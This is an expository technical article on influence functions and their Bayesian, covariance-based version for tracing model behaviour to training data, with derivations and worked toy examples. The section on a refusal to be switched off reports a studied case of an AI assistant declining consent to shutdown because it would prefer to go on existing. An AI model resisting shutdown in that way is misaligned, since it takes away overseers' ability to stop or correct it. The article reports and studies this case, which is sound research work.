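# Bayesian influence functions: tracing model behaviour to training data by sampling nearby parameters

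## The attribution question and where the classical formula breaks down

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the network's error, measured on each example by a loss function, is small across a large set of examples. After training, the examples influence the model only through its parameters, and a large language model has billions of parameters shaped by hundreds of millions of documents. People use attribution to find mislabelled or poisoned data, to choose what to train on, and to learn whether a model is repeating one text or generalising from many.

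Many of these methods descend from the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced into robust statistics in 1974 and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. The classical formula contains the inverse of a very large matrix, and for neural networks that inverse usually does not exist. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for trained neural networks that replaces the inverse with a covariance.

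### A refusal to be switched off

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) examines a dialogue in which a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would prefer to go on existing. The model could be combining remembered sentences, imitating characters in fiction, or drawing on something more general it has learned about agents and their goals. Each of these would lead to the same words, so the transcript alone can't show which explanation is right.

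The researchers scored passages of pretraining text by how much an extra copy of each would raise the probability of the refusal. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a science fiction passage in which the ship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. Others described a man close to death in a desert and the daily struggle of a person with chronic illness. These passages share the refusal's theme but few of its words. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages merely contained words such as "continue" and "existing", and were about bishops in colonial America or coalition politics in Israel.

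The contrast suggests but does not establish that larger models generalise more abstractly. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the corpus, and they computed influence on pretrained models, while the assistant that wrote the refusal had been trained further. More fundamentally, this interpretation depends on what the influence scores measure.

### Data weights, observables and retraining

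Let ℓᵢ(w) be the loss on training example i when the network has parameters w, and let there be n examples. Give each example a data weight aᵢ, so that training minimises

L(w, a) = a₁ℓ₁(w) + a₂ℓ₂(w) + … + aₙℓₙ(w).

In ordinary training, every example has a weight of 1. A weight of 0 removes the example, and a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice. We write ŵ for the parameters that ordinary training reaches.

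An observable φ(w) is any number computed from the parameters w. The usual choice is the loss on a query, which is the input, or input and answer, for which the model's behaviour needs explaining. In the shutdown case, the query is the user's request and the refusal, and the loss is the negative log probability that the model assigns to the refusal.

The most literal way to measure an example's contribution is leave-one-out retraining, which means setting aᵢ to 0, training again from scratch, and measuring how much φ changes. This requires a full training run per example, which rules it out for any large model. More computing power would not fix its other weaknesses. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result is very sensitive to randomness in training, such as the order of the data, and that it can miss the effects of groups of examples. If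 the corpus contains five near-copies of the Hal passage, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, even though the five together matter a good deal.

### Deriving the influence function

The influence function replaces deleting an example with slightly changing its weight in the training loss. Let ŵ(a) be the parameters at the minimum that training reaches when the examples have weights a. The influence of example i on φ is the derivative of φ(ŵ(a)) with respect to aᵢ, evaluated where all the example weights equal 1.

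At a minimum the gradient of the total loss is zero:

a₁∇ℓ₁(ŵ(a)) + … + aₙ∇ℓₙ(ŵ(a)) = 0.

This holds for every set of weights close to 1, so the left-hand side stays at zero when aᵢ changes, and its derivative with respect to aᵢ is zero too. The weight aᵢ enters the expression in two places. It multiplies ∇ℓᵢ directly, and it shifts the point ŵ(a) at which all the gradients are evaluated. Adding the two effects gives

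∇ℓᵢ(ŵ) + H · dŵ/daᵢ = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss at ŵ. The implicit function theorem supplies the missing guarantee: if H is invertible, then ŵ(a) really is a smooth function of the weights near the starting point, and it makes sense to differentiate it. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives dŵ/daᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(ŵ), and the chain rule carries that movement over to the observable:

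**influence of i on φ = −∇φ(ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ).**

In mechanical terms, the gradient ∇ℓᵢ is the force that example i exerts on the parameters, and the Hessian H is the stiffness with which all the examples together hold the parameters in place. H⁻¹ therefore converts force into displacement, and ∇φ converts displacement into a change in the observable.

The formula can be checked on a model with a single parameter w, fitted to data y₁, …, yₙ with loss ½(w − yᵢ)² on each example. The total loss is smallest when w is the average of the data, ŵ, and its Hessian is n, so the formula gives (yᵢ − ŵ)/n as the influence of example i on w. Lowering the example's weight from 1 to 0 should then move w by (ŵ − yᵢ)/n. Deleting the example actually moves w by (ŵ − yᵢ)/(n − 1), so the approximation is very accurate when n is large.

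Sign conventions differ between papers, which causes a lot of confusion. Here, influence means the effect of raising an example's weight. When the observable is a query loss, an example with negative influence helps, because raising its weight lowers the loss, and an example with positive influence harms. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same convention. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of the answer as their observable, so helpful examples have positive influence. Sindlinger and colleagues also give helpful examples positive scores, because they measure the effect of removing an example. Many papers also average the loss over examples, whereas the formula above sums it. Averaging multiplies every score by n but doesn't change the ranking.

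The formula is attractive in practice because it requires no retraining. For a given query, one computes the vector H⁻¹∇φ once, then computes each training example's gradient and takes its inner product with that vector.

The derivation requires that ŵ be an exact minimum, where the gradient is zero. The Hessian there must also be invertible, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction and no setting right beside ŵ is equally good. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but neural networks usually meet none of them. Engineers stop training before it converges, to save money or avoid overfitting, and the parameters of a large network can typically move in many directions without changing the training loss.

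### What a flat direction does to the formula

Suppose a model with two parameters, u and v, always predicts u + v, and is fitted to 100 numbers yᵢ with the loss ½(u + v − yᵢ)². The loss is lowest whenever u + v equals the average of the data, so the minima form a line. The Hessian is 100 times the two-by-two matrix whose entries are all 1. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the total loss along two directions. The curvature is 200 when u and v rise together by equal amounts, and 0 when one rises as the other falls by the same amount. Because one eigenvalue is zero, the Hessian has no inverse. Changing aᵢ shifts the whole line of minima, so there is no single answer to where the minimum goes. Such minima are called degenerate.

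The usual repair is damping, which adds a constant λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal and so raises every eigenvalue by λ. Along an eigenvector with curvature h, the inverse then has the weight 1/(h + λ). Damping barely changes this weight when h is much larger than λ, but when h = 0 the weight is 1/λ, which is very large if λ is small.

In the perfectly symmetrical model this does no damage, because no example's loss changes along the flat direction and the huge weight multiplies zero. Directions that are *almost* flat can do damage. Suppose that 96 of the 100 examples still have the prediction u + v, with labels that average zero, and that the other four depend very slightly on the difference between the parameters. Two of the four have the prediction 1.01u + 0.99v, and two have 0.99u + 1.01v. Each pair has one label of +1 and one of −1. The minimum is now a single point, u = v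 = 0, and the Hessian is invertible, with eigenvalues 200 and 0.0008, so the classical formula formally applies.

As the query, take an input with prediction 0.99u + 1.01v and correct answer +1. How does the training example with prediction 1.01u + 0.99v and label +1 influence the loss on it? The two inputs are nearly identical and so are the answers, so one expects the example to help. Splitting the formula into its two directions gives

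influence = −2/(200 + λ) + 0.0002/(0.0008 + λ).

| Damping λ | Steep direction | Nearly flat direction | Influence on the query loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0100 | +0.2500 | +0.2400 (harms) |
| 0.001 | −0.0100 | +0.1111 | +0.1011 (harms) |
| 0.01 | −0.0100 | +0.0185 | +0.0085 (harms) |
| 0.1 | −0.0100 | +0.0020 | −0.0080 (helps) |
| 10 | −0.0095 | +0.0000 | −0.0095 (helps) |

The sign of the answer depends on a constant that the analyst picked. The top row is the correct derivative for training that reaches the exact minimum. The other examples constrain u + v so tightly that the model can fit the upweighted example better only by moving along the valley, which pushes the prediction on the query the wrong way. But per unit of added weight, u would have to rise by 12.5 and v fall by 12.5, along a slope so gentle that gradient descent would take a very long time to get there. A training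 run of realistic length would stop near where it began, and the lower rows describe that case better.

Researchers have not settled on a damping constant. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) sets the damping of its EK-FAC method (a leading approximation, explained below) to 10⁻¹². *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library, sets the damping to one tenth of the average eigenvalue in each layer. In the toy model, the first choice effectively gives the top row of the table and the second gives the bottom row. The toy model was built so that the result flips, and real scores average over many directions, but the classical theory gives no reason to prefer one setting over the other.

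In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the equivalent of discarding the flat directions. On two small image-classification tasks, they kept only directions above a chosen curvature. This made the scores worse at predicting the results of actual retraining, and the scores kept improving as the solver made progress in directions of lower and lower curvature. The flat directions therefore carry information about influence, so it is a serious problem that their weight is so arbitrary. Wang and colleagues also show that an iterative solver can add damping without the user noticing. Stopping it after J steps of size α has roughly the effect of adding 1/(αJ) to the damping constant.

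### The question that damped influence answers

Adding λ to the diagonal of the Hessian is the same as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w − ŵ‖² to the training loss, which keeps the parameters close to their current values ŵ. A damped influence function therefore describes retraining with this penalty. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) uses this observation to explain why influence scores so often disagree with leave-one-out retraining.

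They split the disagreement into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap.** Leave-one-out retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the influence function starts from the trained ones. With many minima available, the two can end in different places.
- **Proximity gap.** The damping penalty keeps the solution near ŵ, and real retraining has no such tether.
- **Non-convergence gap.** If the network had not finished training, further training changes it whether or not anyone deletes an example.
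- **Linearisation error.** The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
- **Solver error.** Practical algorithms invert the matrix only roughly.

Across regression, image and language tasks, the three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement, and the two errors were small. In a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest component. Bae and colleagues deliberately use "gap" for a difference between two questions and "error" for a wrong answer to a single question.

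They then identified the problem that the formula does solve and named its solution the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, one starts from the trained parameters and minimises a sum of three terms. The first penalises departures from the trained model's predictions on the training data, the second is the loss on the example in question, scaled by the small change in its weight, and the third penalises distance from the trained parameters. For common losses, the first term amounts to training on soft labels that the model itself produced, so the trained parameters minimise it exactly even if training stopped early. The solution shows the effect of slightly changing one example's weight while otherwise keeping the model's predictions and parameters close to their original values.

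To test this account, Bae and colleagues deleted single training examples from a handwritten-digit task and compared the influence estimates with the change in test loss under each procedure. The Pearson correlations were as follows.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
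| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiment used only 20 deletions per network, so the individual figures in the first two columns are noisy, and a value such as −0.55 means little on its own. But the gap between those columns and the last is too large and too consistent to be chance. Rank correlations with the proximal response are a little lower, falling to 0.52 for LeNet.

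Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are less fragile than their reputation, because they give accurate answers to a different question. That question is good enough for finding mislabelled examples but much less satisfying for explaining the shutdown refusal. Someone who asks where the refusal came from wants to know what the model would have been like had it never read such stories, and a measure that holds nearly all of the model's predictions fixed reveals little about that. Grosse and colleagues accept the proximal response as their target and check their approximation against it, but they leave open how well it captures the effects of training, and they expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network. This reading remains standard, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) repeats that the classical formula is undefined for singular Hessians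 and that the damped one is exact for the proximal problem. Increasing the damping constant, which is part of that problem's definition, makes the formula more accurate for the proximal problem but takes the problem further from retraining.

### Approximating the curvature of a large network

The second obstacle is the Hessian's size. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang used an iterative solver, LiSSA, which can need thousands of steps per query, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient. Later methods differ mainly in what they substitute for the Hessian.

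**GradSim** replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score reduces to the inner product of the query's gradient and the example's gradient. The idea goes back to a 2020 method called TracIn, which sums these products over checkpoints saved during training, weighted by the learning rate. The score also has a meaning apart from the classical formula, because one step of gradient descent on an example changes the query loss by about minus the learning rate times this inner product. As the damping λ grows, the inverse of H + λI approaches the identity divided by λ, so the damped formula's ranking of examples approaches GradSim's. GradSim avoids the problem with flat directions by treating all directions as equally stiff. In the toy model above, it would rank the example as helpful.

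**EK-FAC**, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, was introduced in 2018 for optimisation, and Grosse and colleagues scaled it to language models in 2023. It starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian obtained by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, and which never has negative curvature. It ignores curvature between layers, so each layer has its own block of the matrix. Within a layer, each token's contribution to the gradient is a product of two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC treats these vectors as statistically independent, so the block factors into one matrix of input statistics and one of output-gradient statistics. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 10¹² entries with two matrices of a million entries each. The eigenvectors of the two small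 matrices combine into eigenvectors for the whole block. The eigenvalue correction then re-estimates the eigenvalues by measuring how much the gradients vary along each of these eigenvectors, using labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Finally, EK-FAC adds λ to every eigenvalue and divides by the result.

EK-FAC's layer-by-layer structure can hide a flat direction without resolving the problem it causes. If u and v in the first, symmetrical toy model sat in different layers, EK-FAC would discard the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, leaving a matrix with curvature 100 along each parameter. This matrix can be inverted, but it gives influences on the model's predictions that are exactly twice as large as they should be. Kreer and colleagues stress that fitting the factors to more data does not reduce structural errors of this sort. ASTRA, the method of Wang and colleagues, reduces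 them by using the EK-FAC matrix to speed up an iterative solver for the Gauss–Newton system itself. This adds a few hundred steps per query.

**TRAK** (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network with a logistic regression. It replaces the model's output, the log-odds of the correct answer, with a linear approximation around the trained parameters, so each example's features are its gradient. These gradients have as many entries as the model has parameters, so TRAK shortens them by multiplying them by a random matrix, which roughly preserves their inner products. It then applies a standard leave-one-out approximation for logistic regression. The resulting score is the inner product of the training and test examples' short gradients, weighted by the inverse of the short gradients' second-moment matrix, times one minus the probability that the model gives to the training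 example's correct label. Training examples that the model confidently gets right therefore tend to receive small scores. Finally, TRAK averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues note that the central step is equivalent to an influence function with Gauss–Newton curvature, so TRAK is also an influence-function method.

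*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces **TrackStar**, a method that can search an entire pretraining corpus, in this case 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) for a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar first divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, which the optimiser already recorded during training. It then uses a random projection to shorten the gradient to 65,536 numbers. Next, it applies a curvature correction based on the second moments of the shortened gradients. It mixes the second moments from training examples and queries to play down whatever all the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template. Finally, it scales every gradient to length 1 so that passages with unusually large gradients don't appear in every list. The score is therefore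 a cosine between −1 and 1, which ranks examples well but no longer estimates how much the query loss would change. The method stores each training gradient once and can reuse it for any later query.

These designs are old by the standards of late 2026, but people still use them. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) released an open-source attribution library with the first public implementations of TrackStar, MAGIC and SOURCE. MAGIC and SOURCE differentiate through the training run, so they do not need the network to be at a minimum. *dattri-LLM* compares its own implementations with Bergson's versions of EK-FAC, TrackStar, MAGIC and SOURCE. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* compares EK-FAC, TRAK and TrackStar with LoGra, another method based on projected gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues wanted scores for many queries, so they did not use MAGIC or SOURCE,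 which scale poorly in that setting. They chose GradSim, TrackStar and K-FAC. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, which they had found brought no clear gain. Apart from the methods that differentiate through the training run, current practice is still to choose an approximation to the Hessian and invert it.

### From one parameter setting to many

The classical formula has difficulty with flat directions because it tracks how a single minimum moves, and a flat valley has no single minimum. One can instead track a posterior, a probability distribution over parameters that favours settings with low training loss. Samples from it are dense where the loss is low and sparse where it is high. For the symmetrical model with prediction u + v, the samples form a band along the line of minima, narrow across the line and long in the direction that the data do not constrain.

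An observable has an average over the scattered points. Giving example i more weight changes the loss landscape slightly, which redistributes the points and shifts the average. The Bayesian influence of the example is the rate at which the average changes with that weight. It equals the negative covariance between the example's loss and the observable, a result Kreer and colleagues recall from statistical physics. Computing it requires no inverse Hessian and no isolated minimum, because the points simply spread more widely along flat directions.

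If a valley in the loss has no end, the data don't limit how far the sampled points spread along it, so the distribution needs another constraint. For a single trained network, Kreer and colleagues use a quadratic penalty on the distance from ŵ, the same term that damping adds to the classical formula. The new method therefore still has an arbitrary constant, but the constant now controls how far the points can move from the trained network.

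## Influence as a covariance over the posterior

The classical influence function differentiates φ(ŵ(a)), the observable at a single minimum. Its Bayesian counterpart differentiates the average of φ over a posterior, which gives each parameter setting w a probability density proportional to

π(w) · exp(−L(w, a)).

Here L(w, a) is the weighted training loss, as before, and π(w) is the prior, which weights parameter settings independently of the data. With a flat prior, which weights all settings equally, reducing the total loss by 1 multiplies the density by about 2.7. When each ℓᵢ is the negative log probability that the model assigns to example i, as in language modelling, this distribution is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

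### Deriving the covariance

Write E[φ] for the average of φ over the posterior. It is a ratio of two integrals over all parameter settings:

E[φ] = M/Z, where M = ∫ φ(w) π(w) exp(−L(w, a)) dw and Z = ∫ π(w) exp(−L(w, a)) dw.

The weight aᵢ enters both integrals only through the term aᵢℓᵢ(w) in the exponent. Differentiating with respect to aᵢ therefore multiplies each integrand by −ℓᵢ(w):

∂M/∂aᵢ = −∫ φ(w) ℓᵢ(w) π(w) exp(−L(w, a)) dw,

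∂Z/∂aᵢ = −∫ ℓᵢ(w) π(w) exp(−L(w, a)) dw.

Dividing by Z turns these integrals back into posterior averages, −E[φℓᵢ] and −E[ℓᵢ]. The quotient rule then gives

∂E[φ]/∂aᵢ = (∂M/∂aᵢ)/Z − (M/Z) · (∂Z/∂aᵢ)/Z = −E[φℓᵢ] + E[φ]E[ℓᵢ].

The average of a product minus the product of the averages is a covariance, so with all the weights equal to 1,

**Bayesian influence of i on φ = −Cov(ℓᵢ(w), φ(w)).**

Ohkubo and Iba (2026) give the same proof in *PosCoSeA*, with log-likelihoods in place of losses. A log-likelihood is the negative of a loss, so their covariance has a plus sign.

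Raising aᵢ by a small amount η multiplies the density at every w by exp(−ηℓᵢ(w)), up to a constant, which moves probability towards the settings of w that fit example i well. If those settings also tend to have a low loss on the query, the two losses have a positive covariance and the average query loss falls. The influence is then negative, which means that the example helps.

The derivation never differentiates with respect to w, so the formula needs no Hessian or minimum and applies equally well to a network whose training stopped early. It does require Z to be finite for all weights near 1 and the derivative to pass inside the integral. In *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017) give the sufficient condition that fixed functions with finite integrals bound the integrands for all nearby weights. The symmetrical model with prediction u + v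 fails this condition under a flat prior because its infinitely long valley makes Z infinite.

One can estimate the influence by drawing parameter settings from the posterior with all weights equal to 1, recording ℓᵢ and φ at each, and taking their sample covariance. This posterior is the same for every training example and observable, so the same draws can be used for all of them.

### From robust statistics to neural networks

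Giordano and colleagues credit variants of this identity to Diaconis and Freedman in 1986 and to several statisticians in the 1990s and 2000s, who wanted to know how much a Bayesian conclusion depends on the choice of prior. The theorem covers any quantity that changes the log density smoothly, so a parameter of the prior can take the place of a data weight. Variational Bayes, which approximates a posterior with a simpler distribution, often gives good averages but poor covariances. Giordano and colleagues used the theorem in reverse, differentiating those averages to get better covariances.

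Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, applied the identity to individual data points. They asked how much a posterior average would vary across random samples of the data, such as different sets of people answering an election poll. The standard bootstrap estimates this by refitting the model to many resampled data sets, but their method needs only one set of posterior draws. It computes an influence score for each data point, defined as n times the covariance between the quantity of interest and that point's log-likelihood, and takes the variance of the scores across data points.

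They proved that this variance estimate converges to the right value when the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. They also showed that it generally fails when the number of parameters grows with the data and many of them stay uncertain. The derivative remains exact in that case, but the second-order effects of changing many examples' weights at once no longer become negligible, and a sum of first-order influences misses them. Neural networks have many parameters that the data barely constrain, so scores added up over large groups of training examples should be treated with caution.

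Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, studied the matrix W of posterior covariances between pairs of observations' log-likelihoods. With training losses as observables, the Bayesian influences among training examples are the entries of −W. Iba also uses a formula for the second derivative. In terms of losses, the second derivative of E[φ] with respect to aᵢ and aⱼ is the average of the product of the deviations of φ, ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ from their means. It measures how the effect of one example depends on the weight of another, which matters when a corpus contains near-duplicates.

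Ohkubo and Iba checked the first-order formula against actual refitting. They simulated data sets of 50, 100 and 200 counts, with more variation than their regression model allowed for, and removed each observation in turn. The posterior covariances correlated strongly with the changes in the fitted coefficients, even though the model was wrong. The models had only a handful of parameters, so the result supports the formula but doesn't show that sampling can be done well enough to use it on a large network.

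The identity came to neural networks from statistical physics, where it links a system's response to a small disturbance with its spontaneous fluctuations. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) shifted the training distribution slightly towards a chosen type of text, such as computer code, and asked how the parts of a transformer with 3 million parameters would respond. Their observable was the loss when only one component, such as an attention head, could vary. The response, which they call a susceptibility, is minus the covariance between this observable and the change in training loss that the shift causes.

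Kreer and colleagues cite this physics result for their formula, and they acknowledge that the same covariance appeared earlier in work on the Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife. They add a local version, restricted to the neighbourhood of one trained network, and apply it to large language models. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) has since used the local version to compare original training responses with their aligned versions.

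### The classical formula as the first term

The covariance contains the classical influence function when the posterior is close to a normal distribution. Suppose that the posterior is exactly normal, with mean ŵ and covariance matrix H⁻¹, and write δ for w − ŵ. Let g_φ and H_φ be the gradient and Hessian of φ at ŵ, and gᵢ and Hᵢ those of ℓᵢ. The Taylor expansions are

φ(w) = φ(ŵ) + g_φᵀδ + ½δᵀH_φδ + …,

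ℓᵢ(w) = ℓᵢ(ŵ) + gᵢᵀδ + ½δᵀHᵢδ + ….

The covariance of φ and ℓᵢ is the sum of the covariances between each term in one line and each term in the other. The constants contribute nothing. The two linear terms have covariance g_φᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, because H⁻¹ is the covariance matrix of δ. A linear term paired with a quadratic one gives an average of three factors of δ, which is zero because the normal distribution is symmetrical. The two quadratic terms have covariance ½ tr(H_φH⁻¹HᵢH⁻¹), by the standard formula for the fourth moments of a normal distribution. Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Therefore

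**Bayesian influence = −g_φᵀH⁻¹gᵢ − ½ tr(H_φH⁻¹HᵢH⁻¹) − ….**

The first term is the classical influence function. H is a sum over n examples, so it grows in proportion to n. The first term therefore shrinks like 1/n and the second like 1/n², so with enough data the Bayesian and classical influences agree.

The trace term is only part of the correction at order 1/n². Pairing the linear term of one expansion with the cubic term of the other contributes at the same order, and Kreer and colleagues leave this contribution inside the remaining sum. Real posteriors are also slightly skewed, which makes the linear and quadratic terms covary. Giordano and Broderick's expansion shows how the two effects combine in a posterior average, which differs from the value at the optimum by a term in the observable's curvature and a term in the third derivative of the log-likelihood, both of order 1/n. The two-term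 formula is exact when all the losses are quadratic.

The argument holds for what Iba calls regular models, whose posterior approaches a normal distribution as the data accumulate. Giordano and Broderick require, among other things, a fixed number of parameters, a unique optimum, and positive curvature in every direction at that optimum. Neural networks break these conditions, and even the first term of the expansion is undefined when the Hessian has no inverse. More data of the same kind do not help, because a direction that leaves every prediction unchanged stays flat. Kreer and colleagues state that the normal approximation is invalid for deep networks. The expansion therefore shows that the new definition agrees with the old one where the old one works, but it gives little information about how the covariance behaves in a neural network.

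The covariance also doesn't automatically fix the problem with *almost* flat directions. In the earlier model of 100 examples, four examples depended slightly on the difference between u and v. All the model's losses are quadratic, so under a flat prior the posterior is exactly normal and the two-term formula is exact. The classical influence without damping was +0.2400. Subtracting half the trace, 0.0288, gives a Bayesian influence of +0.2112, so the training example still appears to harm a query that it closely resembles. The posterior is very long in the nearly flat direction for the same reason that the inverse Hessian is very large there. Changing the sign would require a penalty on distance, as it did with damping. Any advantage of the covariance over damped influence has to come from losses that are not quadratic.

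### Four data points

A regular model with one parameter shows what the trace term means. The data are 0, 1, 2 and 5, the loss for each value x is ½(w − x)², and the prior is flat. The total loss is smallest at the average, ŵ = 2, and its second derivative is 4, so the posterior is normal with mean 2 and variance 1/4. The observable is the loss on a query value of 3, ½(w − 3)².

At w = 2, the query's gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, and the gradient of the data point 5 is 2 − 5 = −3. The classical influence is −(−1)(1/4)(−3) = −0.75. Every loss has second derivative 1, so the trace term is ½ × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.03125. Subtracting it from the classical influence gives a Bayesian influence of −0.78125.

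| Data point | Classical influence | Bayesian influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50000 | +0.46875 |
| 1 | +0.25000 | +0.21875 |
| 2 | 0.00000 | −0.03125 |
| 5 | −0.75000 | −0.78125 |

The Bayesian and classical scores differ because giving a data point more weight also narrows the posterior. For the data point 2, this is the only effect. The minimum already lies at 2, so the extra weight does not move it, and the classical influence is zero. The average query loss is half the sum of the posterior variance and the squared distance from the posterior mean to 3. The extra weight lowers the variance at a rate of 0.0625 per unit of weight, so the average query loss falls at half that rate, 0.03125. All four points narrow the posterior equally, so all four Bayesian scores are lower than the classical ones by the same amount.

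Both scores are slopes, so they can be inaccurate for large changes, and deleting one of only four points is a large change. Deleting the point 5 leaves a posterior with mean 1 and variance 1/3 and raises the average query loss from 0.625 to 2.167. This increase of 1.542 is about twice the 0.781 predicted from the slope. Iba's second-order formula gives a second derivative of 0.953, and adding half of it raises the prediction to 1.258.

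### A minimum with no curvature

Now take a model whose prediction is always w², and train it on two examples with targets +1 and −1. With half the squared error as the loss,

ℓ₊(w) = ½(w² − 1)² and ℓ₋(w) = ½(w² + 1)².

These add up to w⁴ + 1, which is smallest at w = 0. The second derivative of the sum is 12w², which is zero there, so the minimum is degenerate. Let the observable be the prediction w², so that a positive influence means giving the example more weight raises the prediction.

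The damped influence function is zero for both examples, although one would expect the example with target +1 to raise the prediction and the one with target −1 to lower it. At w = 0 the gradients of ℓ₊, ℓ₋ and w² are all zero, so the formula gives 0 · (1/λ) · 0 = 0 for any damping constant λ.

With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−w⁴). Its moments follow from the gamma function: E[w²] ≈ 0.3380, E[w⁴] = 0.25 and E[w⁶] ≈ 0.2535. The variance of w² is therefore about 0.1358, and the covariance of w² with w⁴ is about 0.1690. Expanding the squares gives ℓ₊ = ½w⁴ − w² + ½ and ℓ₋ = ½w⁴ + w² + ½, so

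influence of the +1 example = −½(0.1690) + 0.1358 ≈ +0.051,

influence of the −1 example = −½(0.1690) − 0.1358 ≈ −0.220.

The signs are as expected, and the sizes differ because extra weight on an example has two effects. It pulls the prediction towards the example's target, by 0.136 in either direction. It also makes the loss rise more steeply far from zero, which concentrates the posterior closer to w = 0 and lowers the average prediction by 0.084. The two effects partly cancel for the +1 example and add up for the −1 example. This is a small instance of the higher-order information that Kreer and colleagues claim their method captures. The example losses have no slope at the minimum, but their curvatures of −2 and +2 affect the covariance.

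The true minimizer behaves differently again. If the weight of the +1 example rises to 1 + η, the prediction at the minimum becomes η/(2 + η), which grows at a rate of one half for small η. If the weight falls, the unconstrained minimum would be at a negative w², which is impossible, so the prediction stays at zero. Adding weight to the −1 example also changes nothing, while removing a small amount raises the prediction at a rate of one half.

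| Rate of change of the prediction, per unit of added weight | Target +1 | Target −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Damped influence function | 0 | 0 |
| Bayesian influence | +0.051 | −0.220 |
| True minimizer, when the weight rises | +0.5 | 0 |
| True minimizer, when the weight falls | 0 | −0.5 |

The prediction at the minimum has a kink where the weights equal 1, so it has no derivative there. Concentrating the posterior around the minimum does not recover one. When the whole training loss is multiplied by a growing factor β, the inverse temperature, the average prediction approaches the prediction at the minimum. But its rate of change approaches +0.136 for one example and −0.136 for the other, which matches neither side of the kink. However narrow the posterior is, a small enough change of weight moves the minimum by much less than the posterior's width, so the average always blends the two sides.

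The numbers differ because they measure different things. The minimizer's response depends on the best-fitting parameters after the data change. The damped formula describes a network held near its present parameters by a penalty, and it correctly gives zero for that case. With the penalty (λ/2)w², the minimum stays at w = 0 until the extra weight on the +1 example exceeds λ/2. The covariance describes a whole population of parameter settings, each weighted by how well it fits. Their average prediction is 0.338 even before the data change, although the minimizer predicts 0. Kreer and colleagues accordingly present their method as a kind of distributional attribution, which predicts how the distribution of trained models would shift.

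Like any derivative, the covariance can also be inaccurate for large changes. Deleting the +1 example lowers the average prediction to 0.290, close to the slope's estimate of 0.287. But deleting the −1 example raises it to 0.893, far above the estimated 0.558.

### A Bayesian score that ignores the labels

A Bayesian attribution method can measure changes in uncertainty rather than how an average responds. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model's output on a query would become without them, as measured by entropy. They call this increase information loss.

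A trained network gives a single output for each input, so it has no uncertainty to measure. Tailor and colleagues therefore replace it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, in which two inputs have related outputs when the network's output gradients on them are similar. With normally distributed noise, the uncertainty about an output depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. The scores are therefore also independent of the labels, and they are unsigned, so they do not distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

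Deleting any one of the four data points (0, 1, 2 and 5) raises the posterior variance of w from 1/4 to 1/3, which raises the entropy by ½ log(4/3), or about 0.144. The points are therefore equally important by information loss, but their Bayesian influences on the query loss range from +0.469 to −0.781.

Information loss scores a group of examples as a whole, whereas first-order influence adds up the scores of individual examples, so five copies of a passage receive five times the credit of one. Tailor and colleagues build the group greedily, adding one example at a time and taking account of those already chosen. A related score, information gain, measures how much a group would reduce uncertainty on its own. When they used information gain to choose 500 images from CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification data set, a network trained on those images alone reached 35.3% accuracy, compared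 with 30.8% for random choice and 23.2% for EK-FAC. Much of EK-FAC's deficit came from choosing too many images from some classes.

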